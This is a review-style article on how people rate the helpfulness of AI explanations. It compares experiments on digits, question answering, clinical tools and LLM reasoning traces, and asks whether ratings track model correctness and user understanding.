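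People may also want to know the correct class, but FGNS shows only the class that the network chose. Someone looking at a misread Kannada digit can learn that it is a poor specimen of that class, but not which digit it really is. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes an earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues with a program that recognised sketches. When the program misclassified a drawing, showing examples from the correct class, such as other doodles of avocados, improved people's understanding of the system and their view of its abilities, while examples from other classes did not. People may therefore value typical examples more when these come from the correct class, although a system that has just made an error has not identified that class.

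Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups either. Ford and Keane see this as a possible benefit, because FGNS made people more accurate without making them trust an unfamiliar system too much. That is plausible, since the network was wrong on half of the items participants saw. But Ford and Keane report no average trust scores, so we cannot tell whether either group's trust suited the network's performance.

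The evidence that FGNS left trust unchanged is also weaker than the evidence that it left satisfaction unchanged. For satisfaction, partial eta squared was only 0.015 (p = 0.993), so there is no sign of a change. For trust it was 0.12, larger than the 0.085 for the improvement in correctness ratings. The trust result was not significant (p = 0.153) because the test spread the effect over eight separate questions, so FGNS could have changed trust without this study detecting it.

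No replication of the FGNS study seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Ford and Keane tested the method on only one set of digits. They note that it needs well-formed prototypes and meaningful patches, which may be hard to obtain for natural photographs. For example, a median of a thousand photographs of dogs would probably be a blur, unlike a median of a thousand handwritten 0s, which still looks like a 0.

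In a different task, typical examples also improved people's performance without a matching improvement in what they reported. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested explanations of a program that had learned to drive a simulated racing car. Some participants saw prototypes, which were representative driving situations, and others saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the program would fail but did not increase their overall reported confidence. This result is only partly comparable, because confidence in one's own predictions is not the same as a helpfulness rating, and the study compared prototypes with no explanation instead of a weaker one.

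## Ratings in other tasks, and whether they track understanding

Ford and Keane's participants judged only handwritten digits, and the explanations were always training examples. Other researchers have collected similar ratings for film reviews, questions about pictures, reading comprehension and a drink-driving app. Most of these studies appeared before 2025 and used models much weaker than today's. Their findings about people are probably less outdated than their findings about models, since a rater can react to a visible mistake whatever system made it.

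### Ratings that hardly depended on correctness

The main contrary result comes from Hase and Bansal, who found no significant difference between ratings for right and wrong outputs. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME, for example, weighted words or features, while Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word almost guarantees the output.

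Hase and Bansal's rating question differed from Ford and Keane's. Students answered "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal told them to give higher ratings to explanations that showed the model's reasons, whether or not its output was correct. The students also saw the true label of every item they rated, so they never had to find the errors themselves.

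For film reviews, people rated explanations of correct outputs 4.44 on average and explanations of errors 4.12. For income records, the averages were 5.09 and 4.64. These gaps cover about 5 and 7.5 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 17 to 32 per cent in the digit experiments.

Both differences are still in the same direction as Ford and Keane's, and the study was small. If we combine the published margins of error as if the averages were independent, the gap for film reviews is roughly between −0.5 and 1.2 points, so it could be as large, relative to the scale, as the gap for Kannada digits. For income records, the gap is roughly between 0.1 and 0.8 points. That range excludes zero, even though Hase and Bansal report that neither difference was significant. Our calculation ignores that the same students rated both kinds of output, so it cannot overturn their test. But their data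 seem to fit a small gap better than no gap.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be useful when the output looks wrong. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23, while "funny", "moment" and the model's baseline added up to 1.04. A reader who considers the review negative can see which words outweighed "sucks" and could reasonably rate this explanation highly.

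However, the ratings did not predict how well students understood the model. In the counterfactual simulation test, students rated each explanation and predicted the model's output for an altered input. Hase and Bansal estimated how much the chance of a correct prediction changed when the rating rose from 4 to 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for reviews and from −2.6 to 5.3 for income records. Any relationship was too weak for them to detect, though as they point out, this does not prove that ratings and understanding are unrelated.

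The students also did not always give the most useful explanations the highest ratings. A composite of several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve their predictions. Explanations that showed a similar training example, with the features that mattered to the match, received the lowest average rating for income records (4.20), but across the two datasets they were the only ones that clearly improved predictions about altered inputs, by 9.5 percentage points.

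An explanation can suit the original input and still be little use for predicting the model's output when that input changes. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", Anchor gave only the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output. The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave students no basis for a prediction. The model's output changed to negative, which only 7 of 13 responses, across all the methods, predicted.

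### Rating an explanation before seeing the answer

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, asked people to rate explanations of answers they had not yet seen. The system answered questions about pictures, such as "What is the man doing?", and 90 people completed 10,513 trials. On trials with explanations, people saw the picture, the question and an explanation, such as a heat map of the areas that counted most towards the answer. They rated how much the explanation helped them predict whether the system would be right, and then made the prediction. They then saw the system's answer and the correct one.

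When the system was wrong, people given explanations predicted its success or failure significantly better than a control group did (p < 0.0001). When it was right, the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). The result for wrong answers is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treated every trial as independent, although 15 people in the control group supplied 4,124 of the trials.

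The ratings did not reflect this benefit. When the system was right, people who rated an explanation higher predicted better. When it was wrong, higher ratings went with worse predictions. (A figure caption reverses the two conditions, but Alipour and colleagues describe the pattern this way in both their results and their conclusion.)

Both halves of this pattern could arise if people predict success more often when they find an explanation helpful, whether or not the system is right. Suppose they predict success on 80 per cent of the trials where they find the explanation helpful and on 40 per cent of the others. When the system is right, their predictions are correct 80 per cent of the time with explanations they find helpful and 40 per cent of the time with the rest. When it is wrong, those figures are 20 and 60 per cent. The ratings would then measure people's confidence in the coming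 answer, not their understanding of the system. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a similar pattern for language models, where people who found an explanation helpful were more inclined to believe a wrong answer.

Confidence was also a poor guide to understanding. The group that could redraw the heat map and see how the system's answer changed was more confident in its predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate.

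Alipour and colleagues do not report average ratings separately for right and wrong answers, so we cannot tell whether their participants found explanations of wrong answers less helpful. Participants who had not seen an answer could react only to the explanation itself, so a gap in their ratings would suggest that explanations of errors look worse even to people who do not know there is an error.

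### A clear gap in reading comprehension

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a larger effect of correctness in a study where 136 people evaluated answers to questions about short texts. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer in the text was "Khagan", but BERT, an older language model, answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Participants judged whether each answer was correct, then rated from 1 to 5 how much the explanation had helped them judge it. They never learned whether their judgments were right.

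Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers, with one type of explanation or none. Some explanations were saliency maps, in which an algorithm or other people had highlighted words in the text. Others were written by people or ChatGPT. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that the explanations came from the AI, so that a preference for human work would not affect the ratings.

People rated explanations of correct answers as significantly more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, for both highlights and written explanations. The test statistic for correctness was 73.62 for highlights and 44.76 for written explanations, where a value near 1 would be typical if correctness made no difference. These statistics measure how reliable the gap is, not its size in points. The type of explanation mattered much less. Among written explanations, there was no detectable difference between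 text written by a person, text written by ChatGPT and text taken straight from the source.

Participants accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers but caught 52 per cent of the wrong ones. They rated explanations of errors lower on average, even though they believed about half of those errors. As with the digits, splitting the ratings by whether participants accepted the answer would show whether the gap came mainly from those who noticed the mistake. Some explanations of errors may also have been worse. For example, when a wrong answer came from a person, the researchers used a written explanation based on a misunderstanding of the text.

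People who found explanations more helpful tended to judge the answers less well (r = −0.26). Highlights from an algorithm called integrated gradients scored 1.2 points lower for helpfulness than human highlights, yet people who saw them judged 81 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 72 per cent for human highlights and 79 per cent for no explanation. These differences in accuracy were not significant. Pafla and colleagues suggest that unhelpful-looking highlights might make people more careful, but the results don't establish this.

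The negative correlation also depends on the proportion of wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, and nearly everyone accepted the right ones, so almost all the variation in scores came from how many wrong answers people rejected. A sceptic who disliked the explanations would do well in this experiment, but the same scepticism would raise their score very little if only one answer in twenty were wrong.

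### The same cases in a familiar and an unfamiliar setting

Ford and Keane could not separate the effect of familiarity from differences between the two sets of digits. Celar and Byrne (2023) came closer in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* by giving the same cases different labels. Some participants tested an app that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and others tested one that predicted whether a chemical was safe to handle. Both apps used the same numbers and logic, but the chemical app replaced body weight and units of alcohol with technical terms such as exposure limit and pH.

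Participants rated the helpfulness of explanations for 16 decisions from 1 to 5. They found explanations more helpful for the familiar drink-driving app than for the chemical app in two experiments where the app was always right, and less helpful in two where it was always wrong. These results imply a larger gap in ratings between right and wrong decisions for the drink-driving app, just as Ford and Keane found a larger gap for Arabic numerals than for Kannada.

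The comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, so it gives only indirect evidence of a gap within one person's ratings. Celar and Byrne also reversed the explanations whenever they reversed the decisions, so a wrong decision might come with the explanation that someone was under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. Anyone who knows about alcohol would find this implausible, but they might accept an equally arbitrary explanation about an unfamiliar chemical. The low ratings in the familiar setting may therefore be a response to bad explanations as much as to bad decisions. The twin system's neighbours, by contrast, can reflect the network accurately even when it makes an error.

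These experiments also show that the relationship between ratings and performance depends on how performance is tested. When the app was right, people in the first experiment rated counterfactual explanations ("would have been over the limit if...") as more helpful than causal ones ("was under the limit because..."), but they then predicted the app's decisions on new cases equally well with either. In the second experiment, people rated the same explanations but then decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations made more accurate decisions, although their ratings were only slightly higher and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

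### Ratings when the explanation itself is inaccurate

Baer and colleagues varied the accuracy of the explanations but kept all the AI's decisions correct. Their experiment therefore can't compare ratings for right and wrong outputs, but it shows whether people's ratings respond to explanations that misdescribe a model. Each item was an irregular curve whose class depended on a hidden peak or valley. A heat map marked the part of the curve that the simulated AI had supposedly used. The marked region overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

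After 20 practice items with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more curves. They averaged 69 per cent correct with fully accurate heat maps and about 54 and 53 per cent with the two least accurate kinds, where guessing would give 50. They gave their ratings once, at the end. Among those shown fully accurate heat maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups that predicted little better than chance, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed.

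Only the group with fully accurate heat maps showed a consistent relationship between ratings and prediction accuracy, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43 for the five rating questions. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. Ratings may therefore be least informative when explanations are flawed, which is when a researcher would most want a warning. But each group had only about 50 people. By our estimate, a correlation of 0.28 in a group that size is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.5, so the difference between groups needs to be replicated. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because almost everyone in the two least accurate groups scored near chance, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with ratings.

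Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch with real saliency maps and 166 participants. Satisfaction and trust did not differ between the three methods they tested, although Grad-CAM improved people's ability to assess the classifier the most of the three.

### Ratings by doctors, and a newer result split by correctness

Clinical studies often collect a single overall rating, so their results can't show whether people rate explanations of errors lower than explanations of correct predictions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors considered AI suggestions for treating sepsis and rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the suggestions.

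*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports how clinicians responded to a system that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. They generally liked seeing its predictions, whether or not these were accurate. They liked the explanations much less, and more than a third gave the saliency maps the lowest possible score. These clinicians apparently judged the value of a prediction separately from that of its explanation, which people judging digits may find harder.

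Doctors in other studies have been more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that clinicians generally view saliency maps and similar explanations favourably, but that the most rigorous studies are less encouraging. In one of them, the diagnostic accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to only 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation.

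*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) analysed correct and incorrect antidepressant recommendations separately, which can reveal effects that an overall average would hide. When the recommendation was correct, the type of explanation affected neither the clinicians' accuracy nor how useful they found the system. When it was wrong and came with an explanation based on the patient's features, clinicians chose the right treatment 26 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without a recommendation.

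*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a newer paper, reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants said they used the explanations more when the AI was correct (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent). The difference was significant but modest, with a partial eta squared of 0.055, compared with 0.754 for the helpfulness gap in Ford and Keane's 2025 study. Using an explanation is also different from finding it helpful, since a person may use one to reject the AI's verdict.

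### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments with Ford and Keane's.

| Study | Task | Explanation | When people rated it | What they knew about correctness | Helpfulness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and Keane | Judge the labels of digits | Three training examples | With each output | Only what they could see for themselves | Yes, about 0.7 to 1.3 points out of 5 |
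| Hase and Bansal | Predict a model's outputs | Feature weights, rules, edits or similar examples | With each explained output | The true label | Small, reported as not significant |
| Alipour and colleagues | Predict whether a system will be right | Heat maps, objects or text | Before seeing the answer | Nothing until after their prediction | Not reported |
| Pafla and colleagues | Judge answers about a text | Highlights or text | After judging each answer | Only what they could work out | Yes |
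| Celar and Byrne | Predict an app's decisions or make their own | Counterfactual or causal sentences | With each decision | Only what they already knew of the subject | Larger in the familiar setting, comparing across experiments |
| Baer and colleagues | Predict a simulated AI's decisions | Heat maps of varying accuracy | Once, at the end | The AI was never wrong | None possible |

Knowing the true answer probably does not explain why Hase and Bansal found such a small gap. English readers could recognise most of the misread MNIST digits without being told, and they showed a larger gap for MNIST than for Kannada. The comparison between the drink-driving and chemical apps also suggests that the gap is larger when people can recognise errors. If only knowledge of errors mattered, Hase and Bansal's students, who could see the true labels, should have shown a large gap.

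The task may have affected the ratings somewhat. Hase and Bansal's students had to learn how the model behaved, including when it failed, so an explanation of an error gave them something they could use. Ford and Keane's participants were done with each item once they had judged it. But Celar and Byrne's participants also knew they would have to predict an app's decisions, and they still gave low ratings to explanations of wrong decisions about drink-driving. Those explanations were implausible by design, so the study is hard to compare with Hase and Bansal's on this point.

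The form of the explanation cannot account for everything either. Feature weights can show which words misled a model, whereas three neighbours from the wrong class mainly present evidence for the wrong label. But Pafla and colleagues found a clear gap with highlighted words, which are more like feature weights than neighbours.

The wording of the question seems the most likely reason. An explanation can make clear why a model made a mistake without helping someone who wants to know the right answer. Hase and Bansal asked only about the model's reasons and told students to disregard correctness, while participants in the studies with clear gaps judged whether the explanation was helpful. Hase and Bansal's students also had more technical training than typical online participants and had passed a test on the procedure, so they may have been better at following that instruction.

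No experiment in the table varied only the wording. A direct test could show everyone the same misread digits and neighbours, ask half how helpful the neighbours were, and give the other half Hase and Bansal's question and instruction. Telling a random half of each group the true labels would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of knowing about the error.

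## Explanations written by language models

When a model misreads a digit, a search through its training data can return only existing images, which may not support the wrong label well. A language model, however, can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. If explanations of errors get low ratings because they look worse, the ratings gap that Ford and Keane found with digits should shrink when a language model writes the explanations.

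Some models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it instead of the full text. A model can also explain its own or another model's answer afterward. The trace, the summary and the later explanation don't necessarily reflect how the answer was produced.

### Judging answers without being able to check them

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared these forms of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, because people who can check an answer may ignore the explanation. So they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

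Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct verdict.

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer, one also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace written by another model. The remaining two groups saw explanations by DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer. For one group, V3 explained why the answer was correct. For the other, it gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

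Participants first said whether the answer was correct, then rated their confidence and trust. Those who had seen an explanation also answered yes or no to the question "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" The table counts a "yes" as a helpful rating.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
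|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

False trust is the share of wrong answers among the answers that people judged correct. The answer-only group accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, for a false trust of 52/110, or 47.3 per cent. (The percentages for this group and the two-sided group fit 24 participants, not 25.) The one-sided group accepted 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, for a false trust of 58/132, or 43.9 per cent. The one-sided group accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did, but its false trust was lower because the difference in accepted right answers was larger.

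By Palod and colleagues' own definition and figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone, although they write that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it. The share of wrong answers accepted is a simpler guide to whether people missed errors, and it was highest with the one-sided explanation.

However, the difference from the answer-only group was less than four percentage points, and the paper reports no test of it. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the two kinds of post-hoc explanation. In a model that accounted for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). But a simple comparison of the two percentages does not rule out the possibility of no difference.

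### Arguments for and against the answer

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group did, which suggests that the explanations didn't just make them more suspicious of every answer. Their verdicts were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the answer-only group. This difference was significant in the statistical model, though the separate differences for right and wrong answers were not.

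An argument against an answer may not identify a mistake in it. In one example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. V3's case for the answer worked through the calculation, while its case against listed possible slips, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of one half. Such a list might prompt people to check the steps, but they could not learn from it whether R1 had made any of those slips. Comparison with a group that saw the same general warnings on every problem would have shown whether the specific arguments mattered.

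People rated two-sided explanations as helpful significantly less often than one-sided ones. Anyone choosing between the two by ratings would therefore have picked one-sided explanations, even though people accepted more errors with them.

The ratings also don't fit the question, which asked how the model had reached its answer. The one-sided explanations were rated highest, but a different model wrote them afterwards without seeing R1's working. R1's own traces were rated lowest. A trace may not be faithful either, but R1 at least produced it on the way to the answer. People seem to have rated how easily they could follow an argument, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

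Length may have contributed. A trace can run to many paragraphs of repeated checking, whereas the other explanations were limited to about 250 words. People often read even short explanations superficially. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 87 per cent of the participants who saw an explanation with a hidden instruction failed to follow it. The explanations in that study showed how much each fact about a student had counted towards a prediction, and the instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People may read more closely when the problem is harder.

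### Calculating the gap from the published figures

Palod and colleagues report how many answers people accepted and how often their verdicts were correct, both for the explanations people found helpful and for those they did not. They do not report helpfulness separately for right and wrong answers, but readers can calculate it from these figures.

The trace group gave 200 responses, half of them to right answers:

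- People rated the trace helpful in 56.5 per cent of responses, which is 113.
- They judged the answer correct in 86.7 per cent of those 113, which is 98. False trust among the 98 was 43.9 per cent, so 43 of the answers were wrong and 55 were right.
- Their verdicts were correct in 55.8 per cent of the 113 responses, which is 63. Accepting right answers accounts for 55 of these, so the other 8 must be wrong answers that people rejected.
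- That leaves 7 right answers that people rejected although they found the trace helpful.

The same steps give the numbers for traces that people did not find helpful.

| Answer and verdict | Trace rated helpful | Trace rated not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Right, rejected | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Wrong, accepted | 43 | 11 | 54 |
| Wrong, rejected | 8 | 38 | 46 |

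People therefore rated traces as helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. These counts are calculated from rounded percentages and do not appear in the paper, but they add up to 100 right and 100 wrong answers and reproduce the published acceptance rates. The next table gives the same calculation for every type of explanation.

| Share rated helpful | Right answers | Wrong answers | Answers judged right | Answers judged wrong |
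|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 76% | 21% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 85% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 87% | 75% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 75% | 68% |

The helpfulness gap was 11 percentage points for traces and 2 for one-sided explanations. If we treat every response as independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 25 points for traces and from about −8 to 12 for one-sided explanations. The study is too small to show that the two gaps differ, or that either is above zero. Percentages of "yes" answers are hard to compare with averages on a five-point scale, but neither gap resembles the large, consistent one for digits.

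### Ratings and the reader's own verdict

Ratings of the traces differed much more by whether readers judged the answer right than by whether it was right. People found the trace helpful in 76 per cent of the cases where they judged the answer right and in 21 per cent of those where they judged it wrong.

People rated the trace helpful for 73 per cent of the right answers they accepted and 80 per cent of the wrong answers they accepted. For the answers they rejected, the figures were 28 per cent for right answers and 17 per cent for wrong ones. Whether an answer was correct therefore made little consistent difference once people had decided whether to accept it. If ratings had depended only on that decision, the gap in helpfulness ratings between right and wrong answers would have been between 11 and 12 points. The actual gap was 11 points, and it was small mainly because people accepted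 so many wrong answers.

The pattern fits the idea that people rate an explanation by whether they agree with the output, but it does not show whether their agreement or their opinion of the explanation came first. Participants gave their verdict before they rated the trace, so those who had rejected an answer may have rated the trace lower to be consistent. They had also read the trace before giving the verdict, so a clear trace may have persuaded them to accept the answer and led them to answer "yes" when rating it. An easier problem might make the trace easier to follow and the answer easier to believe, and some people may say "yes" to most questions. An experimenter could learn more by asking half the participants to rate the trace before giving their verdict.

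People who rejected an answer still found the one-sided explanation helpful 75 per cent of the time. This is reasonable, since someone can understand how a model reached a wrong answer. But when people who rejected an answer were asked the same question about traces, only 21 per cent of their responses were positive. Asking about the model's reasoning, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore does not always separate people's ratings of an explanation from their judgement of the answer.

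### When a small gap is a bad sign

People rated one-sided explanations about equally helpful whether the answer was right or wrong, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's ideal that ratings should not depend on correctness. But people also accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers that came with these explanations. The similar ratings could mean that the explanations made errors easy to understand, or that fluent text made errors as satisfying to read as correct answers. The high acceptance rate points to the second.

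In a larger study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional assistant, which was wrong on half of them. Depending on the question, the assistant's response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers gave ChatGPT each answer and had it write an explanation to justify it, so the explanations for right and wrong answers were similar in style.

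Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well the response justified its answer and whether it contained information that helped them decide on their own. The second is closer to a helpfulness rating. The table shows the average for right answers, followed by the average for wrong ones.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good justification | Helped me decide |
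|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 | 2.56 / 2.91 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 | 5.14 / 5.32 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 | 4.90 / 4.59 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 | 6.13 / 5.62 |

When people saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification of right and wrong answers almost identically, and they rated the responses with wrong answers as slightly more helpful for deciding. Kim and colleagues had selected questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible from the start. This probably explains why people found the responses with wrong answers more helpful.

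Adding sources to the explanations produced a larger gap, of about half a point on both ratings, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. Most people never opened a source, but those who did gave the correct answer to 37.0 per cent of the questions the assistant got wrong, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

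A visible flaw in the explanation had a similar effect. Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them there. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. They also rated the contradictory explanations as worse justifications (5.13 against 5.59). Removing the contradictions would probably have improved the ratings and led people to accept more errors. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

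*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Across two experiments, 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

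People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60 at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Readers who can hardly tell which answers are wrong have little reason to rate the explanations of those answers lower.

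Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, people scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating how sure the model was. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where this wording matched the model's own probability for its answer, and on those people distinguished right from wrong answers better. But this was a simulation from existing responses, and it did not improve the accuracy of the answers people chose themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all much less capable than those of late 2026.

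### Later experiments, including newer models

Several experiments published in 2026 also found that how people judge an explanation can differ from how they use it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people predictions by GPT-4o about whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

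*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in answers about research papers to the evidence for them. People reported less trust in the language model when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. Fifty participants looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into some of the solutions, and later chose the format they preferred. The most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, got 26 per cent of the votes, and plain step-by-step reasoning got 22 per cent. But participants found the faulty step in 95.5 per cent of the plain solutions that had one, and in only 57.1 per cent of the planned ones. They also raised fewer false alarms about correct solutions in the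 plain format (7.7 against 19.2 per cent).

The preference differed by two people, and the false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 and 5 mistaken responses out of 26, so the contrast needs a larger test. Participants also correctly recognized one of the plain format's strengths, since more of them chose it than any other format as the easiest for detecting errors. The task tested only error detection, not diagnosis.

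The clearest counterexample also comes from a newer model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 students saw the answers either alone or with one kind of support.

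| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They also gave these explanations the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so in this case higher ratings went with better performance. The advantage in overall accuracy was large and significant. The result for corrected errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

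An explanation of a wrong answer may have helped here because the students could check it. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the argument against the text. The participants who judged DeepSeek R1's answers were chosen because they could not do this. The students also had university training in science or engineering and earned money for every correct answer.

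Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles, where students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. With explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, students accepted 84.2 per cent of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones, the lowest rate among the groups with AI support. The differences in correction rates between groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further (48.8 per cent) but made the students more confident. The puzzles and the LSAT questions involved different models and different skills, so either could explain the contrast in results.

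Cohen and colleagues collected ratings on every LSAT question but reported only overall averages. They have released the participants' individual responses, so it should be possible to calculate whether students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations of wrong answers lower than its explanations of right ones.

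## Explanations that make errors look more correct

An explanation can also change how correct people think a model's output is. When a model misreads a handwritten digit, people who are shown training examples resembling it as an explanation rate the wrong label as slightly more correct, even though people in similar experiments find explanations of errors less helpful.

### Digits with real and unrelated examples

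*Play MNIST For Me!* reports two experiments by Ford, Kenny and Keane, with 165 and 184 participants. In both, one group saw MNIST digits with the network's labels and the twin system's nearest neighbours. The control group saw unrelated labelled images in place of the neighbours, so only the first group's extra images were evidence for the network's label.

In the first experiment, people gave misclassified digits an average correctness rating of 1.82 with real neighbours and 1.62 with unrelated images. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Ratings of correct outputs did not change, perhaps because people already rate correct MNIST outputs close to the maximum, as they did in Ford and Keane's 2022 experiment.

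Most people still did not think the errors were correct after seeing the neighbours, since all four averages for errors are near the bottom of the scale. A rise of 0.20 in an average could mean that everyone became slightly less certain, and that nobody missed an error because of the neighbours. But it could also mean that one rating in twenty jumped from 1 to 5, in which case the neighbours caused people to miss 5 per cent of the errors.

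The unrelated images might also have made the control group judge outputs more harshly, if people took the images as a sign that the program was confused. That would probably have lowered the group's ratings of correct outputs too, but those ratings were not lower. A third group that saw only the digit and its label would show whether the images had this effect.

People trusted the classifier less once more than 4 per cent of its outputs were wrong, and explanations did not restore that trust. A higher error rate also led people to rate individual errors as more correct, and it had a larger effect than the neighbours did.

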